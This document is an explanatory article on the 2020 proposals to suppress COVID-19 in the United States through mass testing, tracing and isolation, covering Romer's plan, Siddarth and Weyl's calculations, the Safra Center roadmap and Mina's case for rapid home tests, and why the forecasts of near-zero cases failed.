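# Mass testing for COVID-19 in the United States: the 2020 forecasts of near-elimination and why they failed

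## How testing can stop an epidemic

COVID-19 began spreading across the United States in early 2020, and by April most Americans were under stay-at-home orders. Nobody could say when a vaccine would come. That spring and summer, a number of economists, epidemiologists and commentators proposed testing most of the population repeatedly, isolating the people who tested positive, and letting everyone else go back to work. Some also wanted contact tracing, in which health workers or phone apps find the people a patient has met. Others thought cheap, frequent tests could be nearly enough by themselves. Both groups argued that cases could fall close to zero within weeks or months, before a vaccine was available.

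Cases did not fall close to zero. A summer wave followed, then a much larger winter one, and the virus was still circulating years after vaccination began in December 2020. Serious people had expected testing, alone or nearly alone, to end the epidemic because of a short calculation about how epidemics grow and shrink. The calculation is right, but testing ends an epidemic only if enough people test, and enough of those who test positive stay home, soon enough.

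### R and the threshold at 1

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. At R = 2, each infected person infects two more, and at R = 0.5, two infected people produce one new infection between them (UK Health Security Agency, *The R value and growth rate*, 2022). The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1, even though people are still infecting each other.

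A control measure can therefore work without preventing every transmission. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the value of R in a population with no immunity and no precautions. The Royal Society's *Reproduction number (R) and growth rate (r) of the COVID-19 epidemic* (2020) puts the share of people who must be immune to halt transmission at 1 − 1/R0, or 60% for the early Wuhan figure of R0 = 2.5. The same calculation applies to testing. If isolating infectious people prevents 60% of transmissions, R drops to 1 even if nobody is immune.

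The share of transmission that must be blocked depends on the starting value of R, known as R0, which nobody knew precisely in 2020. In *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing*, Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2020) estimated R0 at 2.0 from the early growth of the epidemic in China, which would mean blocking half of all transmission. They also noted that cases seemed to be growing faster in Western Europe. If a higher R0 was the cause, they thought it implausible that isolating cases and tracing contacts could control the epidemic there unless nearly everyone used a tracing app.

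R shows whether an epidemic is growing or shrinking, but its speed also depends on the generation time, the interval between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. Ferretti and colleagues estimated a mean generation time of 5.0 days from 40 pairs of patients. The number of new infections therefore multiplies by R roughly every five days. At R = 2.5, 100 new infections a day become nearly 10,000 a day after 25 days.

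When R is below 1, new infections decline by the same rule. Siddarth and Weyl (2020) set a target of R = 0.75 in *Why We Must Test Millions a Day*. The table compares that target with R = 0.95, starting from 10,000 new infections a day and assuming a five-day generation time.

| Days | New infections a day at R = 0.75 | New infections a day at R = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 1,780 | 7,350 |
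| 60 | 317 | 5,400 |
| 90 | 56 | 3,970 |
| 120 | 10 | 2,920 |

If R is 0.75, infections halve every 12 days; if it is 0.95, they halve every 68 days. The first epidemic is nearly over in four months, while the second takes almost two years to reach the same point, assuming that R stays constant, which it never does. A modest shortfall in testing or isolation is enough to raise R from 0.75 to 0.95. Hopes of near-zero cases within a season therefore depended on R being well below 1.

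### Spread without symptoms

Mass testing would have been unnecessary if people infected others only while visibly ill, because the sick could have stayed at home. SARS, the related coronavirus disease of 2003, came close to meeting this condition, since it almost never spread before symptoms appeared.

SARS-CoV-2 differed in that it often spread before symptoms appeared. Ferretti and colleagues split their R0 estimate of 2.0 by route: 0.9 from people who had not yet developed symptoms, 0.8 from people who had them, 0.2 through contaminated surroundings and 0.1 from people who never developed any. Isolating every patient as soon as symptoms began would remove the 0.8 and leave about 1.2, or a little less if isolation also stopped patients from contaminating surfaces. The epidemic would slow but keep growing.

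Other models with different assumptions reached the same conclusion. *SARS-CoV-2 Transmission From People Without COVID-19 Symptoms* (Johansson, Quandelacy and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 2021) attributed 59% of transmission to people who had no symptoms when they passed on the virus, with 35% from those who would later fall ill and 24% from those who never would. Siddarth and Weyl assumed an R of 2.5 without controls, 20% of infected people never feeling ill, a test that misses 20% of infections, and symptoms that begin a third of the way through the infectious period. Under these assumptions, testing only people with symptoms and isolating those who test positive leaves R at about 1.4.

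Moghadas, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2020), in *The implications of silent transmission for the control of COVID-19 outbreaks*, simulated a population of 10,000 with the age structure of New York City, in which each infected person initially infected 2.5 others on average. Even when every symptomatic person was isolated immediately, the virus infected more than a quarter of the population. To keep the total below 1%, health authorities would also have had to find and isolate between 33% and 42% of infected people without symptoms. That result was encouraging for advocates of testing because it meant that testing could miss most silent infections and still control an outbreak.

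Later work has revised the rough estimates of 2020. *Occurrence and transmission potential of asymptomatic and presymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections*, a 2022 review, found that in most modelling studies, people who never develop symptoms account for less than 15% of transmission, and people who have yet to develop them for more than 40%. A direct measurement suggests a smaller role for spread before symptoms. For *Onset and window of SARS-CoV-2 infectiousness and temporal correlation with symptom onset*, Hakki, Zhou and colleagues (2022) took daily swabs from people in Britain who had recently met an infected person, and grew virus from the samples to see when it was alive. Only 7 of 35 people shed live virus before their symptoms began. The sample is small, nearly half of the infected participants were vaccinated, and people who fill in a symptom diary every day probably notice a sore throat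 sooner than most. Still, prompt isolation at the first symptom might have achieved more than the 2020 models implied. Siddarth and Weyl had thought this unlikely, because quarantining only the sick had failed in every country that tried it.

When nobody knows who is infectious, the remaining option is to keep everyone apart. The Washington think tank IFP links the lockdowns of 2020 directly to the lack of tests. The lockdowns did lower R, but they caused enormous disruption for each infection avoided. At a prevalence (the share of people infected at a given moment) of one in a thousand, which Siddarth and Weyl assumed for early summer, a lockdown confines 999 uninfected people for each infected one. It also leaves most people without immunity, so R rises again when they go out. The Niskanen Center's *A massive surge in testing is the only way* argued mainly that distancing was containing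 the virus, and that infections would start growing again if distancing was relaxed without a replacement, which testing was supposed to provide.

### From a positive test to a lower R

Screening means repeatedly testing people who have no symptoms in order to find the infectious ones. It lowers R through a chain of steps. An infected person has to take the test, the test has to come up positive, and the person then has to stay away from others before most of the infectious period has passed. Call the share of infected people who make it through all of this *c*, and the share of their infecting already done by the time they isolate *d*. Then, roughly:

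R with testing = R without testing × (1 − *c* × (1 − *d*))

Suppose a programme has 80% participation (the share of people who test on schedule) and 80% adherence (the share of positives who actually isolate), and its test detects 80% of the infected people who take it. Multiplying these gives a *c* of only 51%. If isolation begins a fifth of the way through the infectious period, R falls from 2.5 to about 1.5, and the epidemic keeps growing. If masks and caution have already reduced R to 1.2, the same programme lowers it to 0.7, and cases halve about every ten days. The difference between claiming that testing could end the epidemic "alone" and "nearly alone" is therefore larger than the wording suggests.

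The length of the infectious period matters just as much. Siddarth and Weyl spread transmission evenly over 15 days from exposure, but Hakki and colleagues later found that people shed live virus for a median of 5 days. Someone who tests every four days will, on average, take a test two days after becoming infectious. By then they have done 13% of their infecting if the period lasts 15 days, and 40% if it lasts 5. The same testing schedule therefore prevents less transmission when the infectious period is shorter, and it prevents very little if results take three days to arrive.

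### PCR tests, antigen tests and what each is good for

The argument was mainly about two kinds of test. A PCR test copies the virus's genetic material until even a trace is detectable. It needs a laboratory, and results took hours at best and often days. An antigen test is a strip, like a pregnancy test, that reacts to viral protein. It is cheap and gives a result in minutes, but it needs far more virus to turn positive. *Identifying the optimal rapid antigen test for screening* (Jeong, Hart and colleagues, 2026) assumes a baseline threshold of about a million copies of viral RNA per millilitre for a rapid test.

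Sensitivity is the share of infected people whom a test detects. PCR is much more sensitive than antigen tests, but it also detects infections in people who are no longer infectious. In the study by Hakki and colleagues, 53 of 57 infected people shed viral RNA for more than seven days, longer than most of them shed live virus. Advocates of antigen tests argued that the infections these tests missed were mostly in people who were no longer infectious or not yet infectious.

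Hakki and colleagues measured an antigen test against live virus and found that its sensitivity was 92% while infections were waning but only 67% while they were building up, when a screening programme most needs to detect them. They concluded that such tests are poor for early diagnosis unless people use them daily.

Specificity, the share of uninfected people whom a test correctly clears, got less attention, and Siddarth and Weyl assumed no false positives. That assumption is generous when prevalence is low. If a million people are screened, 1,000 of them infected, a test with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity finds 800 of the infected but also flags 9,990 uninfected people. With a specificity of 99.9%, there are 999 false positives, still more than the true positives. This ratio worsens as a country approaches zero cases, so a screening programme needs either a quick second test to confirm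 positive results or a public willing to stay home over a result that is probably wrong.

Screening aims to remove as much transmission as possible from a population, whereas a doctor treating a patient wants the most accurate result for that person and can usually wait a day for it. A case missed in one round of screening may be caught in the next. According to Jeong and colleagues' summary of the modelling literature, frequent testing and fast results matter more in screening than small gains in sensitivity. The best-known advocate of this view was Michael Mina, then an epidemiologist at Harvard. In American Scientist's *Bringing Clarity to COVID-19 Testing*, he defended a testing programme that would look bad to a clinician, arguing that it would reduce 100 infected people to 20 after three or four weeks, when there would otherwise be 500. With a five-day generation time, this implies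 an R of about 0.7 instead of about 1.4.

### Goals and forecasts

Writers in 2020 often confused three different goals. Mitigation means slowing the spread and protecting the vulnerable while accepting that the virus will keep circulating. Ferretti and colleagues cited an estimate that 1.1 to 1.2 million Americans would die even under the strongest mitigation. Suppression means holding R below 1 so that cases keep falling. Elimination means no sustained local transmission, and "near zero" means so few cases that health workers can trace and end each outbreak. Suppression leads to near zero if it lasts long enough, and the table above gives an idea of how long. A government that stops its measures at day 60 has achieved suppression but will probably lose it.

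The predictions also came in two forms. Anyone can check a plain forecast, such as "US cases will be near zero by October", when the date arrives. Most advocates of testing made conditional forecasts, which predict what will follow if somebody takes a stated action. Harvard Magazine's *Rapid Tests Key to Control of COVID-19* (2020), for example, predicted that outbreaks would die out if people who learned that they were infectious changed their behaviour, perhaps by isolating for about six days. High case counts in 2021 neither refute nor support that prediction, because the country never met the condition. Meeting a condition can be nearly all of the difficulty, and governments find it very hard to get people to isolate. A reader deciding what to expect, rather than what to recommend, also needed an estimate of how likely the condition was to be met.

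In spring 2020 there was evidence that near-zero case counts were achievable. South Korea's daily new cases fell from 909 on 29 February to 8 on 23 April without a blanket lockdown. Taiwan had kept its total cases in the hundreds. New Zealand, which had closed its border and imposed one of the world's strictest lockdowns, reported on 8 June that it had no active cases left. Siddarth and Weyl used South Korea and Taiwan as their models for contact tracing.

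None of these places controlled its outbreak by screening its whole population. South Korea tested early and heavily, but it aimed its tests largely at people with symptoms and their contacts; Siddarth and Weyl credited tracing with finding about 75% of its cases. In *The key tool to a safe opening is not social distancing* (2020), the demographer Lyman Stone, who was living in Hong Kong, attributed the success of Hong Kong and South Korea to isolating the contacts of each case, in hotels if necessary, and argued that this reduced the need for mass testing. Such tracing works best when there are few cases. South Korea was confirming several hundred cases a day at its February peak, while the United States was confirming tens of thousands a day by April, after weeks of testing far fewer people per head.

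## The plans of April and May 2020

By April 2020 the United States had more cases than its contact tracers could follow, and it was running too few tests to find the rest. To replace the lockdowns with something more precise, the country had to fix one of these shortages. Paul Romer, an economist at New York University who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize, proposed testing everyone repeatedly without relying on tracing. A group at Harvard's Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics proposed tracing contacts on an enormous scale and testing the people the tracers found. Romer's plan was simpler, but it required several times as many tests, and he probably underestimated the number.

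### Romer's simulation

Romer made his case with a toy model, in posts that the University of Chicago blog ProMarket republished. In the model, 200 symbols representing people move at random around a box, and five of them start out infectious. A symbol that gets close to an infectious one may catch the virus. The model includes no deaths, so every infected symbol recovers after a random period, and it is then immune and no longer infectious.

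In Romer's model, 7% of the simulated people, chosen at random, take a test each day. The test misses 20% of those who are infectious and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Anyone who tests positive goes into isolation for a while and cannot move or infect others during that time. Romer ran the model 50 times over 500 simulated days. Infections peaked early and then fell, reaching zero in most runs, and less than 20% of the population ever caught the virus.

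Romer then asked how much isolation it would take to do equally well without tests. This required isolating 3% of the population, chosen at random, every day, which kept about half the population confined at any time. With tests, around 10% were confined. Romer thought an economy could survive with a tenth of its people isolated, but not with half. Test accuracy mattered less than he expected readers to assume. Even a test that missed four in five infectious people cut total infections almost in half compared with no testing.

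Romer warned, in capital letters, that he had not calibrated the model to real data, and he told readers not to rely on any of its numbers. The warning applies especially to the runs that ended at zero. In a closed group of 200 with lasting immunity, infections always reach zero eventually because the virus runs out of people to infect. Testing changes how many people are infected before then. A ceiling of 20% infected is also far from near-elimination, since in a country of 330 million it would allow up to 66 million infections and, at the 1% death rate Romer considered realistic, up to 660,000 deaths. The simulation is a good argument that isolating people based on test results disrupts life much less than a general lockdown, but it is not evidence that testing 7% of Americans a day would have ended the epidemic.

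### Everyone, every two weeks

Romer nevertheless used the 7% figure in a policy plan. The United States would test every resident once every two weeks, or about 25 million tests a day, and build enough spare capacity to double that in an emergency. American laboratories were then running about 150,000 tests a day. Romer put the plan's cost at $100 billion a year, with $73 billion for 20 million tests a day at $10 each and the rest for equipment, training and supplies. He estimated that the lockdown was costing $500 billion a month, so by his figures the programme would pay for itself if it shortened the lockdown by a week.

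Health workers, police and paramedics would be tested first, followed by grocery clerks and other essential workers, then teachers and others the country urgently wanted back at work, and finally everybody. People with symptoms would stay at home instead of being tested, which would save the tests for people who felt well. Romer expected university and national laboratories to supply the capacity, since recent research suggested that gene-sequencing equipment at a single site might handle millions of samples a day. He considered contact tracing useful but thought nobody should depend on it.

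His stated aim was to keep total infections below 5% of the population until a vaccine arrived. That limit is about 16 million people, fewer than in the simulation but far more than "near zero" suggests.

The plan would also have isolated many healthy people. If one in a thousand of the 25 million people tested each day carried the virus, a test with the simulation's error rates would find 20,000 infected people and wrongly flag about 250,000 healthy ones. If everyone with a false positive isolated for two weeks, around 3.5 million healthy Americans would be in isolation at any time.

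Compared with a lockdown, 3.5 million is a small number. But the comparison becomes less favorable as the country reopens, because people who have returned to work have more to lose from a false result than people who were already stuck at home.

### Siddarth and Weyl's calculation

Siddarth and Weyl had already studied nearly the same policy in a paper for the Safra Center dated 8 April and reached a much less encouraging result.

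Suppose that everyone takes a test every *x* days. The test misses 20% of infected people, and Siddarth and Weyl assumed that it would go on missing the same people however often they took it. These people infect 2.5 others each, as they would without any testing. The remaining 80% learn that they are infected at their next scheduled test. Since an infection is equally likely to begin on any day between two tests, they wait *x*/2 days on average. Transmission is spread evenly over 15 days in this model, so by then they have done a share of (*x*/2)/15 of their infecting. Adding the two groups together gives:

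R = 2.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × (*x*/2)/15)

R reaches the target of 0.75 when the bracket equals 0.3. The people the test never finds account for 0.2 of that, which leaves 0.1 for everyone else. Solving 0.8 × *x*/30 = 0.1 gives *x* = 3.75 days. Testing 330 million people every 3.75 days takes 88 million tests a day.

Under Romer's schedule, *x* is 14 and the formula gives an R of about 1.43. On these assumptions, testing every American every two weeks would slow the epidemic considerably but not stop it. With a generation time of five days, new infections would still grow almost ninefold in a month. Just holding R at 1 would require testing everyone every seven and a half days, or 44 million tests a day.

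The formula has no term for prevalence, so untargeted testing takes as many tests when a thousand people are infected as when a million are. Siddarth and Weyl considered this an enormous drawback. They also found that testing people who came forward with symptoms did not reduce the number of routine tests needed, because routine testing frequent enough to control the epidemic would usually detect infections before symptoms began.

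An appendix to the paper has two cruder models, which estimate that random testing would require 41 million to 50 million tests a day. Its contributors cautioned that none of them was an epidemiologist. Rough models can easily differ by a factor of two, and all of these figures are well above Romer's.

### Why Romer's answer was different

On 22 April, Matthew Cleevely, Daniel Susskind and three co-authors published a critique of Romer's calculations in CEPR's *Covid Economics* (2020), a journal of quickly vetted research on the pandemic. The five British and Australian researchers, most of them economists, admired Romer's focus on testing. They said that they were only checking the maths, as he had asked people to do, and concluded that he had made a mistake.

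In a talk on 3 April, Romer had estimated the share of infectious people who would be in isolation at any time by multiplying the share of people tested each day (7%), the share of infections the test detects (70%, a worse test than he assumed in the simulation), and the number of days a person spends in isolation (14). The result was 0.69, which would lower R from 2.5 to about 0.75.

Cleevely and colleagues pointed out that doubling the amount of testing in this formula puts 138% of infectious people in isolation. As they reconstructed it, the formula works only if everyone the tests will find over two weeks goes into isolation on the first day. In reality, these people keep infecting others until they are tested. Random selection makes the problem worse, because some people are tested twice in a week while others wait a month. If a random 7% of people are tested each day, about 36% will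 still be untested after two weeks.

In their corrected model, an infected person has some chance of being tested on each of 14 infectious days, and each test has some chance of missing the infection. The model also assumes that half of infected people develop symptoms after five days and isolate themselves, which helps Romer's case but was missing from his calculation. Even so, more than 21% of the population would have to test every day to bring R down to 0.75, and 13% to bring it down to 1. At Romer's 7%, R would be about 1.3.

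All three calculations in the table start from an R of 2.5.

| Calculation | R if 7% of people test each day | Share of people who must test each day for R = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Romer's talk | about 0.75 | 7% |
| Cleevely and colleagues | about 1.3 | 21% |
| Siddarth and Weyl | about 1.43 | 27% |

Cleevely and colleagues were more optimistic than Siddarth and Weyl mainly because they assumed that some people would isolate when they felt ill. If nobody did, their testing requirement would rise from 21% to 26%. If results arrived the next day instead of the same day, the requirement would rise from 21% to 27%, about the same effect as using a test that missed 30% of infections.

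They thought it impossible to test a fifth of the country every day and suggested a smaller programme, in which doctors, care workers, food workers and others with many contacts would test often and everyone else would not test routinely. Each person would also test on a fixed schedule, since choosing people at random wastes tests. With next-day results, a fixed schedule reduced the share who must test each day from 27% to 17%. They saw Romer's proposal as a way to slow the epidemic until "something else intervenes, like a vaccine". Romer had promised more on Twitter, where he said the pandemic would be "on glide path to 0" once everyone tested every two weeks.

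Romer's next version of the argument was somewhat closer to his critics' position. *Population-scale testing can suppress the spread of COVID-19* (Taipale, Romer and Linnarsson, 1 May 2020) derived two limits from the standard equations of epidemiology. In the best case, every infected person tests before meeting anyone who could catch the virus. The programme then succeeds if two thirds of infected people both test positive and isolate, which 80% compliance and a test with 85% sensitivity would just achieve. In the worst case, people are chosen at random to test each day. With an R0 of 2.4 and a two-week infectious period, at least 10% of the population then has to test daily, even if the test is perfect and everyone complies. That is 33 million Americans a day, well above Romer's target.

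In the version of 28 May, Taipale and colleagues gave a general rule for random testing:

share of people tested per day > (R0 × share still susceptible − 1) ÷ infectious period in days

Here R0 means the value of R after masks, distancing and similar measures but before testing. With an R0 of 1.5, 90% of people still susceptible and an infectious period of five days, the rule requires testing 7% of the population a day, or each person once a fortnight. If life returns to normal and R0 goes back to 2.5, with everyone susceptible, the figure rises to 30% a day. In theory, then, the fortnightly schedule works in a country where other measures have already greatly reduced transmission.

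Siddarth and Weyl's formula supports the same conclusion. In their model, testing every two weeks multiplies R by 0.57, which brings it below 1 only if precautions have already pushed it below about 1.7. Romer's proposal was defensible for a cautious population, but it was attractive because testing was supposed to replace that caution, and testing could not do so.

### What tracing changes

Siddarth and Weyl proposed testing people who were more likely than average to be infected. When someone tests positive, the people they infected are at an earlier stage of infection, so a contact tracer who reaches them quickly can isolate them before they infect many others.

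The calculation was for a system like South Korea's, where tracing finds 75% of cases and the rest come forward with symptoms. Because the test misses 20% of infected people, those it detects must infect only 0.25 people each, which means isolating them a tenth of the way through their infection, after a day and a half. By then a typical person has met 7.5 others. Testing them and five close friends or relatives takes 12.5 tests for each traced case. A case found through symptoms takes about five tests, since four people with flu come forward for every one with COVID-19. The average is about 11 tests per case. At a prevalence of one in a thousand, the system has to catch about 230,000 cases a day, so it needs roughly 2.5 million tests a day, about a thirty-fifth of the number required without tracing.

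Less precise tracing loses most of this advantage. Siddarth and Weyl described a system in Taiwan in which people compared their own location history with the places infected people had visited. It caught 90% of transmissions but sent many uninfected people for tests. In the United States, it would take about 140 tests per case and 30 million tests a day, more than Romer wanted. Siddarth and Weyl expected a patchwork of apps and local systems, and thought the most sensible target was tens of millions of tests a day.

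The low figure also depends on infections being rare. If prevalence were one in a hundred, precise tracing would require ten times as many tests and tracers, while untargeted testing would require no more than before. Taipale and colleagues objected to tracing mainly for this reason. They argued that once new cases exceed what tracers can handle, even briefly, infections grow faster than tracers can follow, and only another lockdown restores control. On 1 May they estimated that if only one case in ten is severe enough to be noticed, a single missed infection leads to about 100 more before anyone finds the cluster. Rising cases don't overwhelm universal testing in this way, but a country has to pay for all of it from the first day.

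### The Safra Center's roadmap

The Safra Center chose tracing, and on 20 April its *Roadmap to Pandemic Resilience* (Allen, Block and colleagues, 2020) proposed a national programme of testing, tracing and supported isolation (TTSI). Danielle Allen directed the center. She and her co-authors, who included Weyl and Siddarth, were mostly economists, lawyers, political theorists and technologists. Allen told Good Morning America that they had begun by asking how much testing the country would need to stop relying on stay-at-home orders.

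Allen and colleagues called for 5 million tests a day by early June, to reopen the country safely, and 20 million a day, ideally by late July, to get everyone back to work. They acknowledged that even 20 million might be too few, although they thought this unlikely. In that case, the country would have to test 30 million to 100 million people a day at workplaces and schools, or go back to distancing.

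"Supported" isolation meant that people who stayed at home would keep their jobs and receive money and health care. At least 100,000 additional tracers would track down contacts, helped by voluntary phone apps that ideally more than 70% of people would install. A Pandemic Testing Board, modelled on the War Production Board of the 1940s, would coordinate the supply of tests. Allen and colleagues had found that those at each stage of the supply chain blamed the others. Test makers doubted that anyone would buy so many tests, and software developers saw little point in building tracing tools while tests were so scarce. Allen and colleagues estimated that the plan would cost $50 billion to $300 billion over two years, compared with $100 billion to $350 billion for each month of lockdown.

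Reopening would go sector by sector, starting with the roughly 40% of the workforce who were still going to work in essential jobs, often without tests or protection. Other industries would follow as testing grew. Allen and colleagues thought the whole economy could be open by August.

By early May the federal government had left most of the work to the states, and a single national number was of little use to a mayor or a county health officer. *Pandemic Resilience* (Allen, Bassuk and colleagues, 2020), a supplement published on 12 May, sorted metropolitan areas into three zones. An area was green if fewer than about one person in 36,000 was infected, red if 1% or more were, and yellow if it fell in between.

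Green zones needed one test a day for every 10,000 residents and a team of five tracers for every 100,000. Yellow and red zones needed 2,500 tests a day and 60 five-person teams for every daily death. The figure of 2,500 was based on South Korea, which had run 25 tests for each case it found at the peak of its outbreak. About 1% of its cases had been fatal, so there were about 100 cases for each death. A country with 2,000 deaths a day would therefore need 5 million tests a day. With that much testing and tracing, a yellow zone could open completely, but a red zone would keep its stay-at-home orders until prevalence fell below 1%.

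The areas that could manage with little testing were also disappearing quickly. In late April, 19 million people lived in green areas, and 1,900 tests a day would have been enough to keep those areas green. By 8 May, no metropolitan area in the country qualified as green.

Allen and colleagues compared the targets then under discussion:

| Use of tests | Tests a day, nationally |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing patients | 100,000 |
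| Tracing contacts and quarantining them without a test | 700,000 |
| Tracing and testing contacts, with only essential workers at work | 2 million |
| Tracing and testing contacts, with everyone at work | 5 million |
| The same, with weak tracing | 20 million |
| Testing the whole population at random | 25–50 million |

In April the target for a fully open economy had been 20 million tests a day. Three weeks later it was 5 million, and only for a surge over the summer, after which most places could test much less. The target was lower because the new plan relied on very good contact tracing. The supplement's estimates for yellow and red zones add up to 700,000 tracers, seven times the starting figure in the April roadmap.

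Congress would pay $74 billion: $30 billion in income support for people in isolation, $25 billion for tests and laboratories, $9 billion for tracers, $5.5 billion for local health offices and $4.5 billion for places where people could isolate away from home. At the salary of $50,000 a year that Siddarth and Weyl had assumed, $9 billion would employ 700,000 tracers for about three months. The plan thus had little money to spare for a surge that started late or dragged on.

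### The July 4 forecast

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, and Puja Ahluwalia Ohlhaver, a medical entrepreneur and fellow of the RadicalxChange Foundation, had both contributed to the supplement. They then made the best-known prediction of the spring in a newspaper article setting out the plan, which the Sun Journal of Maine carried in May. They wrote that if the country followed their road map, Americans could defeat the virus and be "celebrating life, liberty and livelihood by the Fourth of July".

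Tabarrok and Ohlhaver thought the choice between saving lives and saving the economy was a false one, because frightened people do not go to restaurants even when the law allows it. Their example was a Smithfield meatpacking plant in South Dakota, where the company had offered a bonus to employees who came in every day in April. Hundreds of workers caught the virus, and the plant had to close for more than three weeks. Tabarrok and Ohlhaver argued that paying infected people to stay at home, as courts pay jurors, would have the opposite effect.

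Tabarrok and Ohlhaver proposed the same programme as the supplement, with 5 million tests a day for two to three months and $74 billion spent over 12 to 18 months. The country was running a little over 300,000 tests a day. They cited an estimate that existing laboratories could manage 2 million, and expected federal funding to add the remaining capacity. They wrote that red zones that followed the guidelines strictly could turn yellow within four weeks. As evidence that the plan would work, they said it "already has worked" in New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, but all three had started with far fewer infections.

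A few paragraphs before the line about the Fourth of July, Tabarrok and Ohlhaver wrote that getting to green nationwide was possible by the end of the summer, provided testing increased radically.

Only the later date fits their own numbers. The supplement appeared on 12 May, 53 days before 4 July. If the full programme had started that day and immediately lowered R to the target of 0.75, new infections would have fallen by about 95% by 4 July, assuming a five-day generation time. An area with one infected person in a thousand would have reached about one in 21,000, which was still yellow. It would have turned green after about nine weeks, in mid-July, and an area that started at 1% would have taken until late August. Any time that Congress needed to vote the money, and that factories and health departments needed to reach 5 million tests a day, would have pushed these dates back further.

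At best, therefore, the country could have been clearly winning by July 4. "Defeat the coronavirus" is a strong phrase for that, though a generous reader can take it that way, as a patriotic flourish at the end of an opinion piece. Both forecast dates depended on Congress and the states carrying out the plan, and Tabarrok and Ohlhaver did not say how likely they thought that was.

### Objections and replies

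The legal scholar Noah Feldman asked Romer that question on his podcast. Feldman began with a doubt he had heard from epidemiologists, that people might have to test nearly every day because the virus was already widespread. Romer replied that epidemiologists should "do the numbers". He said a test every two weeks would bring R below 1, even if the test missed some infections, and accused his critics of retreating into a "know nothing mode".

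Romer was right that daily testing was unnecessary, because a test every seven days is just enough under Siddarth and Weyl's assumptions. But his own interval was about twice as long, so the epidemiologists he criticized had a stronger argument than he acknowledged.

Feldman then separated the claim that the country ought to run 20 million tests a day from the prediction that it would. He suggested that epidemiologists agreed with Romer on the need for the tests but doubted whether President Trump's administration could deliver them. Romer answered that epidemiologists were not experts in politics or public spending, and that they should state how many tests would control the virus and let others judge whether the country could produce them. He said he had spent his career arguing that unfamiliar things are not impossible. As an example, he said that airport security screened about 5 million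 people a day, which would have sounded absurd before the attacks of September 2001.

This is a reasonable rule for giving scientific advice, because an expert who quietly lowers a target that politicians will probably miss is hiding useful information. But someone still had to estimate the chance that the tests would arrive, and Romer didn't say who should. The economist Robin Hanson did consider what governments were likely to manage, and he argued against attempting containment.

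An article published by the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market think tank, objected that Romer had no way to get 328 million people to take a test every two weeks, a problem that more tests would not have solved. He planned to pay the laboratories but not the people being tested. The article accepted Romer's economics, reasoning that even if the programme cost $300 billion, three times the estimate and a normal overrun for a project of that size, a reopened economy would earn the money back within weeks.

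The author expected willingness to test to vary by group. Nurses would want to test, and police departments could order their officers to. Grocery clerks had less reason to, and people who worked from home, worked for themselves or did not work had no employer to insist on it. Up to a third of Americans might refuse because they thought the virus a hoax or the programme a plot against their freedom. Enforcement would cost money and would probably fall hardest on the poor and on minorities.

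Participation would also decline over time. A business owner who had tested her staff for two months without a single positive result, while local cases were falling, would eventually decide that it was not worth the bother. This may be the article's best point, because it means that success undermines the programme by giving people less reason to get tested as their town approaches zero cases. Siddarth and Weyl's formula has no term for prevalence, which implies that the town cannot cut back on untargeted testing when cases are low unless something else is holding R down.

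The author recommended paying people to test, settling for a realistic participation rate of perhaps 70%, and developing a test as simple as a home pregnancy test. Taipale, Romer and Linnarsson had made similar suggestions on 1 May. They imagined mailing boxes of 50 tests to every citizen. People would report the serial number on each test to collect a cash reward. Infected people would have to isolate, and the government could use further payments or, if necessary, penalties to make sure they did.

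Taipale and colleagues also argued that the programme would be worthwhile even if too few people tested to bring R below 1, because fewer people would catch the virus than without any testing. This is a good reason to test as much as possible, but it doesn't support a forecast of near-zero cases, which fails if R stays above 1. They were firmer about speed, arguing that no amount of testing can stop the epidemic by itself if results take too long to come back. In their version of 28 May, they wrote that the ideal test would be mass-produced and disposable, and that people could use it at home and read it immediately.

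## The case for cheap daily home tests, July to November 2020

The home test that Taipale and colleagues wished for in May already existed as a prototype. Several companies, including E25 Bio, a start-up in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had made antigen tests on paper strips that could cost as little as a dollar each. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which judged every test as a tool for diagnosing patients, had not authorized any of them for use at home. Michael Mina, a Harvard epidemiologist, spent the second half of 2020 arguing that this was the wrong standard. He said that the strips found people while they were contagious, and that the country needed to find those people quickly.

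In the first version of his plan, in August, Mina wanted people to test themselves every day or every other day, according to Harvard Gazette's *Cheap, frequent COVID tests could be 'akin to vaccine,' professor says*. If everyone who tested positive stayed home, outbreaks would "disappear in a matter of weeks". He estimated that existing testing caught fewer than 3% of cases early enough to affect whether the patient infected others. Harvard Magazine's *New Test Paradigm Needed for SARS-CoV-2* reported his claim that a new testing regimen could end the pandemic in three weeks. The political site Hot Air reposted a magazine passage that gave the same three-week figure and described people taking a test before entering a school, an office or a Walmart. It added that other epidemiologists were less sure the plan would work.

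Scientific American's *‘Instant Coffee’ COVID-19 Tests Could Be the Answer to Reopening the U.S.* put the number of tests at 50 million to 150 million a day, enough to test every American from about once a week to roughly every other day.

### Viral load and delay

After someone catches the virus, it takes a few days to reach detectable levels, multiplies very fast, peaks, and then declines more slowly. *Test sensitivity is secondary to frequency and turnaround time for COVID-19 screening* (Larremore et al., 2020), co-written by Mina, submitted in June and published in November, based its model on this pattern. In the model, the viral load passes 1,000 copies of viral RNA per millilitre, about the least that PCR can detect, some three days after exposure. It peaks within another three days at between 10 million and 100 billion copies. It drops below a million four to nine days after the peak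 in people without symptoms, or four to nine days after symptoms begin in people who develop them.

Laboratories had found little or no live virus in samples with fewer than a million copies, so Larremore et al. treated people as contagious only above that level. They gave the rapid test a threshold of 100,000 copies, which means that in their model both PCR and the rapid test detect anyone who is contagious. PCR has an advantage only while the virus climbs from 1,000 to 100,000 copies, which probably takes about a day, and during recovery, when isolating the patient no longer prevents any infections. NEJM Journal Watch's *Rapid, Inexpensive Home Testing for COVID-19 May Get Us Out of This* (2020) made the same argument to doctors in July: if a test misses an infection because there is little virus, "it may not matter very much".

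PCR detects the virus a day sooner, but waiting a day or two for a laboratory result more than cancels that advantage. In an example from Larremore et al., a person is tested two days after their viral load peaks, when 35% of their transmission has already happened. If the result is immediate, isolation can prevent the other 65%. If it takes two days, another 34% happens during the wait, and isolation can prevent only the remaining 31%.

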